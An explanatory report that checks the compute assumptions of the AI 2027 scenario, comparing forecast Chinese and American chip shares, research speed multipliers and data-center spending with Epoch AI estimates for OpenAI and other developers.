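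A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the forecast had already taken Chinese production into account, along with smuggling and legal imports, and that CloudMatrix didn't change the result. In the reply's estimate, the system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy, and those companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones. (The participants also disagreed about whether Huawei had announced CloudMatrix before or after AI 2027 came out. But Huawei's customers had trained language models on earlier Ascends since 2022, so the date doesn't settle whether Dean should have modeled Chinese production.)

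The reply's two numbers imply that if China bought only Huawei's systems, American companies would add 8 to 10 times as much compute in a year as Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the existing gap at five times. China's share would therefore shrink unless it also got a good supply of smuggled or imported chips, as the scenario assumes it does. The reply is better evidence that China stays behind than that its share stays constant.

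Each number also has a weakness. The cost-efficiency estimate comes from the follow-up post, where the AI Futures Project cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Huawei needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia for the same performance. That might double the manufacturing cost, but Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin, so a national project that bought from Huawei at close to cost could make up some of the difference. The project's costs could also rise if Huawei had to replace its Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory with less efficient Chinese parts.

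The investment figure covers company spending in 2025, before the scenario's national project exists. A government that made AI its top priority could spend much more. But the money would help only if there were chips to buy, and the AI Futures Project expects SMIC's chips to remain expensive and behind the frontier through 2027 and 2028. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. If the United States keeps enforcing its export controls as loosely as before, the AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s. If enforcement is strict and extends to chipmaking equipment, China might not reach that point until the late 2030s. The team member who replied thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030.

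The follow-up post also gives China's national project a smaller share than Dean does. It keeps China at about 15% of the world's chips through 2027 and puts two-thirds of China's compute into the project instead of 90%, which gives the project 10% of the world total. The leading American project has 15% to 20%. Dean's 12% is thus at the high end of the team's estimates.

The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative, meaning that they favor China. It assumes that the United States enforces its export controls poorly, that China centralizes almost all of its compute by 2027, and that American companies barely centralize theirs. If China centralized more slowly, or if American companies pooled their chips, the American lead would be larger. But the assumptions could favor China even more. The United States could relax the controls and let Nvidia sell China better chips, which would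 raise China's share without any smuggling.

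## How do the shares enter the two sides' research speedups?

The shares determine how many chips each project has, but AI 2027 has no formula that turns chips into research speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland set OpenBrain's multipliers by estimating how much AIs of a given skill would help its research if its compute stayed fixed. Before the story splits into its two endings, the text gives only one multiplier for DeepCent, which is 10 in August 2027, when OpenBrain's is 25.

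### From OpenBrain's share to its AI workforce

Dean converts the leading company's share into H100e and then divides the chips among their uses. For 2027, his figures are:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
| Part used for experiments | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Experiment compute (H100e) | 1.0M | 1.9M | 3.4M | 5.3M |
| Part used to run AI researchers | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
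| Compute for AI researchers (H100e) | 0.4M | 0.6M | 0.8M | 1M |
| Copies running | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Multiplier | 4 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The row for experiment compute multiplies the two rows above it.)

OpenBrain's compute roughly doubles, from 7 million H100e in the first quarter to 15 million in the last, mainly because the world's stock grows. If that stock rises smoothly from 40 million H100e to 100 million over the year, OpenBrain's share is about 16% in the middle of the first quarter and about 17% in the middle of the last, and it reaches 20% at the end of December.

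To calculate the number of AI researcher copies from the number of chips, Dean assumes that OpenBrain runs the copies on a chip of its own design. The chip does as much arithmetic as 100 H100s and has the memory bandwidth of 200. OpenBrain's 6% corresponds to about 4,000 of these chips in the first quarter and 10,000 in the last.

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. Dean works out both extremes for 1,000 chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model):

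- **Many copies:** Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model takes up 5 and Dean reserves 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the copies' working memory. That is enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. The chip has to read the model and the working memory, 16 terabytes in all, each time the copies produce a token. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.
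- **Few copies:** Ten chips share one model and run only 10 copies, so 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies. Each group of ten reads 5.3 terabytes per token at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second.

Dean chooses points between these extremes. For March 2027, Dean has 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed, while Kokotajlo and colleagues choose a slightly different point, with 200,000 copies at 30 times. Multiplying copies by speed gives 6 million in both cases, so the quantity of labor is the same.

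By the last quarter, the AI workforce produces 3.7 times as many tokens per second as in the first. Part of that increase comes from smaller models, since Dean expects the best model to shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters as algorithms improve. Experiment compute grows about fivefold, because OpenBrain devotes a larger share of a larger total to it, while the multiplier grows 500-fold.

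Compute growth alone can't explain the growth in OpenBrain's research multiplier. From the first quarter to the second, OpenBrain's compute grows by 29% and its multiplier grows 2.5-fold. From the third to the fourth, its compute grows by 25% and its multiplier grows 40-fold. Experiment compute doesn't explain this either, because it nearly doubles over the earlier interval and grows by only 56% over the later one.

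Dean instead links each multiplier to a capability milestone. He labels the multipliers quarterly averages, but they match the end-of-quarter values in the rest of AI 2027, which are 4 in March, 10 in June, 50 in September and 2,000 in December. His table therefore pairs each quarter's average compute with the multiplier that OpenBrain reaches only at the end of that quarter.

### Where OpenBrain's multipliers come from

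Kokotajlo and Lifland define four milestones and estimate a multiplier for each. They also estimate how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. A simulation then divides that time by the multiplier, which rises exponentially between milestones.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Human time to the next milestone | Time with AI help |
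|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, as good as the best human at coding for AI research | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human at all of AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

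(The times are medians. The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.)

Research that would take humans 19 years takes about 0.3 years because the research speed multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during that time. These inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the 19-year figure is 2.3 to 380 years.

Compute matters to the milestones as a minimum requirement. To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because it is close to Dean's figure for running AI researchers. A company with fewer chips might reach the milestone later, because its agents would have to run on less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland give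 no rule for how much later, and a company that meets the requirement doesn't get a higher multiplier for having spare chips.

The two kinds of AI researcher have to meet the same requirements for number and speed, so the multiplier's rise from 5 to 250 across the first three milestones comes from the AIs becoming more skilled.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders cut the time spent writing code about 100-fold. Researchers still have to wait for their experiments, so the gain comes from making better use of the chips. The company can concentrate its compute on its most valuable project (1.5–3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2–2 times), waste less compute on bugs (1.2–2 times) and test more things at once (1.1–1.5 times). The AIs are copies of one another and may share blind spots, which could lower the total by up to a fifth. Together these estimates give about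 5.8, and they settle on a research multiplier of 5. AI 2027 uses 4 for March 2027.

One of the methods behind the multiplier of 25 takes the amount of compute into account. If every researcher at OpenBrain worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower that to 40%, because frontier research uses more compute than safety research.

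They extend this guess to a thirtieth of the compute and get 22%, so the researchers progress 30 × 22% ≈ 7 times as fast. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, which would make it almost 8.) They multiply the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. They then reduce the result for the lack of diversity and arrive at 26.

This calculation uses compute per researcher, not a share of the world's compute. It only covers what happens when the researchers speed up and the chips don't, so the result would be the same for a company with 20% of the world's chips and a company with 5%.

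Another method starts with a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies about a similar situation, and gives 24 after adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland find it somewhat reassuring that this is close to 26, but both methods use the same factor of 2.5 for researcher quality. They derived that factor by surveying eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A third method, which extends the list of gains from superhuman coders, gives 417, which they reject as too high.

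**The multipliers of 250 and 2,000.** The same eight friends estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best rather than its median. Their median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland place the superintelligent AI researcher two of these median-to-best steps above the best human, which makes it about 10 times as productive as the superhuman AI researcher (3.25² ≈ 10). For artificial superintelligence, they multiply the 250 by 8, a rough estimate that allows for diminishing returns.

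Most of the 500-fold rise in 2027 therefore depends on the AIs becoming much better than people at choosing experiments and learning from them. In a note to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they expect compute for experiments to be such a bottleneck that a multiplier above about 25 requires better judgment than any human researcher has.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post that examines the scenario, breaks down how such judgment could add up to a speedup of 2,500:

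- choosing experiments 10 times as well
- learning 5 times as much from each one
- avoiding bugs that would otherwise waste half of them
- using 25 times less compute per experiment

None of these gains requires another chip, but the post calls any one of them a remarkable achievement.

The multipliers also leave out chips that OpenBrain does acquire. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training and experiment compute at the level OpenBrain had when it trained the superhuman coder, while Dean forecasts that experiment compute will grow about fivefold during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this growth among the things they couldn't model. On their assumptions, OpenBrain's actual progress could be faster than its multiplier implies.

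AI 2027 excludes extra chips from its definition of the research multiplier for the same reason it excludes staff cuts. AIs can take better advantage of extra chips than human researchers can, so if the definition counted them, a company could raise its multiplier by buying chips, without improving its AIs. A change in either side's compute share therefore has no direct effect on the multipliers.

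The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model did, largely because it assumes smaller research speedups before that point. This casts more doubt on OpenBrain's multipliers of 1.5 to 3 in 2026 and early 2027 than on its later ones.

### DeepCent's speed in the story

AI 2027 describes DeepCent's speed in much less detail than OpenBrain's. A dash in the table means the text has no figure for that date.

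| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's lag or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | – | Stealing Agent-1 could make Chinese research nearly 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | – | – | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | – | – |
| March 2027 | 4 | – | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | Two months behind, at half of OpenBrain's pace |
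| September 2027 | 50 | – | Two months behind |
| October 2027 | – | – | Two months behind |
| November 2027 (race ending) | – | – | Three months behind |

Dean's supplement and the one on takeoff can't fill the gaps, because they give multipliers only for the leading company.

The figure for early 2026 is hypothetical, because China considers stealing Agent-1 but waits and takes Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster at the time, and stealing it would make China nearly 50% faster than it had been, though not as fast as OpenBrain. A stolen model brings no chips with it, so Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the speedup as a property of the AI that would carry over almost fully to a developer with much less compute. They give no such figure for Agent-2.

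DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. DeepCent is two months behind, so one would expect this if its AIs in August are about as good as OpenBrain's were in June. AI 2027 doesn't explain how Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the figure, but the lag alone is enough to produce it.

The "half the pace" figure, which they attribute mainly to the compute deficit, is harder to explain. The takeoff supplement's definition of the multiplier for DeepCent's AIs assumes OpenBrain's staff and chips. DeepCent would therefore move at 10/25, or 40%, of OpenBrain's pace with equal compute, and more slowly with half as much. The 10 may already account for DeepCent's own chips, despite the definition. Or the deficit may have mattered earlier, by leaving DeepCent with weaker AIs. Without knowing which explanation is right, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in speed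 comes from the chips DeepCent has in August and how much from the quality of its AIs.

Research pace can't be proportional to compute as a general rule in AI 2027, even though DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's pace and, in August, half its share of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a researcher with a tenth of the compute keeps 40% of the speed, whereas a proportional rule would leave only 10%.

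The lag provides a rough check on the pace. DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February, which puts its best model roughly level with OpenBrain's. If OpenBrain's multiplier grows exponentially between the values in the table, the company makes about 56 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress between the start of February and the start of August. DeepCent ends that period where OpenBrain was in June, so it makes about 23 months' worth, or 41% as much. That is reasonably close to half, although DeepCent didn't do all of the research itself, because a spy was still passing it OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets.

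A lag in calendar time can also be misleading when research is speeding up. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind a company with a multiplier of about 1.5, which means it is nine months of ordinary research behind. In August 2027, its lag of two months corresponds to about 33 months of ordinary research. By this measure, the gap has more than tripled even though the calendar lag has fallen by two-thirds.

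Two other things slow DeepCent down besides its smaller share of compute. One is that its mixed and weaker chips are hard to use efficiently, a problem Agent-2 mostly solves. Kokotajlo and Lifland give no percentage for either side's efficiency, but the effect could be large before China steals Agent-2. If OpenBrain's chips ran at 30% of their full speed and DeepCent's at 24%, a 2-to-1 compute advantage for OpenBrain would effectively be 2.5 to 1.

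The other is sabotage. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%. For example, it has to test a dataset many times in case someone has tampered with it. China's attacks slow OpenBrain too, but by less.

### The compute ratio from 2026 to the end of 2027

The amounts of compute are easier to compare than the speeds.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain (H100e) | DeepCent-led project (H100e) | Compute ratio |
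|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 4M | 1.5M | 2.7 |
| February 2027 | 7M | 2M–5M | 1.4–3.5 |
| August 2027 | 12M | 6.2M | 1.9 |
| December 2027 | 20M | 11.7M | 1.7 |

(OpenBrain's first three figures are Dean's averages for 2026 and for the first and third quarters of 2027. In February 2027, the CDZ has 2 million H100e and all of China has 5 million.)

In a note on February 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that OpenBrain still has double DeepCent's compute. If OpenBrain has Dean's 7 million H100e, DeepCent would need 3.5 million, or 70% of China's total. That is plausible, because the project uses almost 50% of that total in mid-2026 and 75% in August 2027.

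The "double" may also be a round number taken from the August shares. The same note says that the other American companies together have five times as much compute as DeepCent. Both ratios are exact with shares of 20% for OpenBrain, 10% for DeepCent and 50% for the other American companies. But by the end of 2027 the ratio in Dean's figures is 1.7, so "double" is about a sixth too high.

The two accounts also differ somewhat on OpenBrain's early compute. In a note on late 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland give its network of data centers 2.5 million H100e and expect this to at least double through 2026. Dean estimates that the company was using only about 1.6 million around late 2025. By the end of 2026, OpenBrain has somewhat more than 5 million in both accounts.

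The ratio falls during the story because China keeps moving more of its chips into the national project, but DeepCent's lag still grows from two months in August 2027 to three in November. Since the compute gap is narrowing, the lag probably grows because OpenBrain's better AIs are improving its next AIs faster than DeepCent's are improving theirs. An early compute advantage could have helped create OpenBrain's lead, which can then keep growing even as that advantage shrinks.

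A note on how OpenBrain trains Agent-4, which appears in September 2027, contains a much larger error. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the project 100 million H100e, which is Dean's figure for the whole world at the end of that year. His figure for the leading company's use in the third quarter is only 12 million.

The mistake affects how quickly OpenBrain could train the model. Their calculation is:

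100 million H100e × 10^15 operations per second × 40% utilization = 4 × 10^22 operations per second

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Agent-4 needs 4 × 10^28 operations to gain the equivalent of ten human lifetimes of knowledge. That would take about 12 days on all 100 million H100e, which is consistent with their estimate of three weeks on a large part of the cluster. But OpenBrain has 12 million H100e, so the training would take more than three months even if it used all of them. If Agent-4 needs that much training, the story's timing for it is doubtful. The error doesn't affect OpenBrain's multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't calculate from its compute.

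### Pooling American compute

OpenBrain's 20% is less than a third of the 70% that American companies have in August 2027. That month in the story, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The government would take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. With DeepCent at 10%, the ratio of OpenBrain's compute to DeepCent's would go from 2 to 5.

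In the slowdown ending, the companies pool their compute voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the companies' leaders accept token payments for the chips and don't sue. In return, the leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure.

OpenBrain gets 50% of the world's compute rather than the full US share of 70% because the rest is in small clusters, runs critical applications, or would be too hard to collect and protect to the required standard. That means the United States would pool about 71% of its compute, close to the 75% of China's compute that DeepCent uses in August.

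With Dean's 12% for China at the end of 2027, the US-to-China ratio would be 1.7 for OpenBrain alone and 4.2 for a pooled American project. If China's share were 9.5%, the ratio for OpenBrain alone would rise only to 2.1. Whether American companies work together therefore affects the comparison far more than an error of two or three percentage points in China's share.

Pooling compute wouldn't change OpenBrain's multiplier, which excludes the effect of extra chips, but it would let OpenBrain run more experiments and so progress faster with the same AIs. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has about five times as much compute as DeepCent, up from twice as much when it was ahead. It still loses its lead, because it spends a few months rebuilding its AI so that people can read its reasoning. The new design performs less well but is much easier to check.

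## Has the leading American developer's share grown as forecast?

OpenAI's share had grown as forecast by the end of 2025. The company had about 1.7 million H100e at that point, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was about 9% of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold, which matches Dean's forecast for around that date. OpenAI is less certain to reach 20% by the end of 2027, because the world's compute stock is growing faster than Dean expected and OpenAI's rivals are also growing quickly.

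### How the estimates work

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of the world's AI compute. The estimate for Nvidia starts from the company's revenue from computing products, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists as $102 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The researchers divide this revenue among Nvidia's chip models based on the company's comments to investors, then use each model's price to work out how many chips Nvidia sold.

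A chip's H100e value is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, but this usually gives the same ratio, because chips tend to run half as fast when the numbers are twice as long.

Most of the 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon published figures. In January 2026, it had raised its estimate of the compute in Google's chips by 36%, because Google seemed to have moved to newer chip models sooner than Epoch AI had assumed.

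Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the stock of chips among owners. It counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Because it relies on company disclosures and what industry analysts have published, it puts a good part of the stock in an "Other" category.

Estimating who uses the chips takes the most guesswork because developers rarely disclose it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate method for each developer. For example, the 2025 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic start from electrical power, while Google DeepMind's starts from all the chips Google owns. Epoch AI tries to exclude uses such as recommending advertisements, so the estimates are close to AGI-development shares. They count all the chips available to a developer, including idle ones. So far, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026)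 covers only American developers.

### The world's compute stock

| End of year | Forecast by Dean (H100e) | Sales data from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5M | about 6.7M |
| 2025 | 18M | about 20M |
| 2026 | 40M | about 50M if recent growth continues |

(The figure for 2024 follows from the estimate that the stock tripled in 2025. The one for 2026 is an extrapolation.)

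Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a lower total for 2025, more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 8, 2026, before the revisions to Google's and Amazon's chips. The Google revision added about 1 million H100e and the Amazon revision removed 1.1 million chips worth about two-thirds of an H100e each, so the two nearly cancel out. Most of the difference between the totals probably comes from later sales. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December.

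The 20 million also includes retired chips and chips below Dean's performance floor, such as Nvidia's H20 (0.15 H100e) and Google's TPU v5e (0.2 H100e), all of which Dean would leave out. In the quarterly figures from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, those two models and Amazon's first Trainium chips total roughly 750,000 H100e by the end of 2024. Removing them would bring the 2025 total closer to Dean's 18 million.

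Dean's forecast for 2025 was partly lucky, though. He started from a stock that was probably about a quarter too large, and then underestimated how much companies would add. His estimate for Nvidia in 2023, 1.2 million H100e, was close to the 1.1 million in the quarterly figures. But he assumed that other manufacturers, mainly Google, had made another 0.8 million that year, and the figures for Google add up to only about 0.2 million. In 2025, companies added about 13 million H100e instead of the 11 million he expected.

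The newest findings, from autumn 2026, are in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Dean's 2.25x isn't directly comparable because it is a growth rate for the whole stock of compute. His figures for new compute grow by 2.2x in 2025 and 2.3x in 2026, slightly slower than the measured rate.

If annual additions grew 2.5x, from 13 million H100e in 2025 to about 33 million in 2026, the stock would end 2026 at about 53 million, a third above Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of the year. Epoch AI also found in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. If that rate applies to the whole stock, it grew from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to about 42 million a year later, already above Dean's year-end forecast.

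Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had not reported any revenue from Rubin by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips show no such lull. Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as in all of 2024.

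### OpenAI's share

OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have published its total power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the same mix that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and calculates the number of chips from the power draw of each type. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. The 90% range for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

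Much of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the company counted only the power for computing equipment. If OpenAI also counted cooling and other overheads, it would have had just over 1 million H100e, and its share would have been about 5% instead of 9%.

A second method, based on spending, supports the higher figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at year-end, given rental prices at the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, for which the spending method gives 506,000 H100e. Dean's estimate of 460,000 lies between the two results.

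OpenAI's share depends on whether the world total includes chips that are waiting for installation, which the table assumes takes three months.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | 386,000 | 1.74M |
| Share of all compute sold | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Share of compute in operation | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| Share according to Dean | 5.4% | about 9% |

Dean adds chips to his stock in the year they are made, so the share of compute sold is closer to the quantity he forecast than the share in operation is. But it slightly understates OpenAI's share, because it compares chips that OpenAI can already use with a total that includes chips not yet installed. If chips took six months instead of three to come into operation, OpenAI's share of compute in operation would be nearly 15%. OpenAI was therefore on or a little above Dean's forecast. Its share grew by 1.4–1.5x during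 2025, and must grow by about 1.5x in each of the next two years to reach 20%.

None of these figures includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e. It makes sense to leave them out when comparing research speeds, because OpenAI probably can't move them to research.

OpenAI used its compute differently from the company in Dean's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its chips roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, including training. Dean expected only 30% to go to customers, which would have left about 1.1 million of the forecast 1.6 million H100e for research and training. OpenAI had about 0.9 million for these uses. So the leader had slightly more total compute than forecast, but about a fifth less for improving its AIs.

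Within research and development, the difference may go the other way, as OpenAI may have started with more compute for experiments than Dean's forecast gave it. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Dean put 40% of OpenAI's compute that year into training runs and 4% into experiments. The categories don't match exactly, because Dean counts generating training data separately and probably includes some exploratory work under training, but 4% still looks too low.

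In its own grading, the AI Futures Project also found that compute growth was mostly on pace. A chip shortage at the leading company is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that AI progress fell behind the story, although the larger share of compute going to customers may have contributed.

### The other American developers

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range for 2025 | Share of compute sold, 2025 | Dean's share for 2027 |
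|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 8.7% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | 7.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 6.0% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | 5.0% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M | 3.1% | 9% or 12% |

(The compute estimates come from Epoch AI for 2025 and, except for OpenAI's, from Epoch AI for 2024. The documentation for the estimates has a slightly higher 2025 figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.)

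The central estimates put Google DeepMind slightly ahead at the end of 2024 and OpenAI slightly ahead at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap so much that either company could have led in both years. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and Meta probably wasn't the leader.

DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't say how many chips its AI lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 69% of them were running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest to DeepMind, which comes to 46% of Google's running chips, or about 1.6 million H100e. The 35% and 57% are informed guesses, and DeepMind's true share of the running chips could be anywhere from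 a third to two-thirds.

DeepMind might have been the leader if the comparison covered only research and development. Google's spending on shared AI research suggests that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D, slightly more than OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40% of Google's compute, which would be about 1.4 million H100e. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud business, because it leaves little compute for recommendation systems and Google's other AI work.

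Anthropic's compute grew fastest, by 5.7x in a year compared with OpenAI's 4.5x. The estimate for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI may have had reasons to understate Anthropic's compute. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests it had even less than the memo states. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google could explain the difference. Known data centers also support a large total, because two Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the other chips it rents.

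Together the five developers had about 22% of all compute sold at the end of 2024 and 31% a year later. Dean estimated 21% for the same group in 2024 and forecast 62–65% for 2027, depending on which of his two figures for xAI is right. The group's share was therefore close to the trajectory he forecast. But he expected OpenAI's lead over Anthropic to grow after 2024, or at least to hold, and in 2025 Anthropic's compute rose from about half of OpenAI's to two-thirds.

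Ownership followed Dean's forecast less closely. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned roughly 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from about 20% a year earlier. Dean had forecast a fall to 18% by 2027. He also expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but its two main data centers held only about 550,000 in total at the end of the year. Google could overtake OpenAI without buying more chips by giving DeepMind more of those it already owns.

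### Spending on data centers

Dean forecast that the world would spend $400 billion on AI data centers in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. His figures include buildings, power and cooling as well as computing equipment. At his price of $25,000 per H100e, the equipment for 2025 would cost $275 billion.

The market research firm IDC puts AI infrastructure investment at $318 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Weekly*, from the newsletter chipbriefing. That is a fifth less than Dean's total but more than his figure for equipment, so the comparison depends on how much of the spending on buildings and power IDC includes.

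Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, far above Dean's $600 billion for the year and close to his figure for 2027. Part of the gap arises because spending is rising, so an annual rate late in the year is higher than the year's total. IDC doesn't expect AI infrastructure investment to pass $1 trillion until 2029, so it is presumably counting different things.

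Comparing growth rates avoids some of this problem. The largest cloud and internet companies increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and planned similar growth for 2026, while Dean's totals rise by about 50% a year. Even the company budgets he used turned out to be too low. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced $320 billion for 2025, 42% more than the $226 billion he lists for 2024.

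The companies may find it hard to keep this up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once spending exceeds that cash, they have to use savings or raise outside money to build more.

OpenAI's own spending is easier to compare. Dean projected that the leading company's computing costs would be $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. (Dean's table of compute use has lower figures, $12.5 billion and $30 billion, so OpenAI is further ahead of that one.)

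### Can OpenAI reach 20% by the end of 2027?

OpenAI's compute would need to grow 3.4x a year to go from 1.74 million H100e to 20 million in two years, which is slower than it grew in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which suggests that OpenAI's compute will roughly quadruple again, to about 7 million H100e. If the world's stock is then about 50 million, OpenAI will have 14%, the share Dean used for around the end of 2026. If its compute only triples, it will have about 10%.

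OpenAI's planned power use for 2027 is also similar to the forecast, but the number of H100e it represents depends on how efficient the chips are. Dean expected the leading company to use about 10 GW in December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast is reportedly "low double-digit" gigawatts. Dean's forecast of 20 million H100e on 10 GW implies 500 watts each, while OpenAI needed almost 1,100 watts each at the end of 2025.

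Epoch AI uses the example of OpenAI reaching 12 GW. If all the new power went to Nvidia's GB200s, which need about 830 watts per H100e, OpenAI would have about 14 million H100e. For OpenAI to reach 20 million, its new chips would have to average about 550 watts per H100e. Nvidia's Rubin chips should lower the average, but OpenAI will probably buy many older chips before Rubin is widely available.

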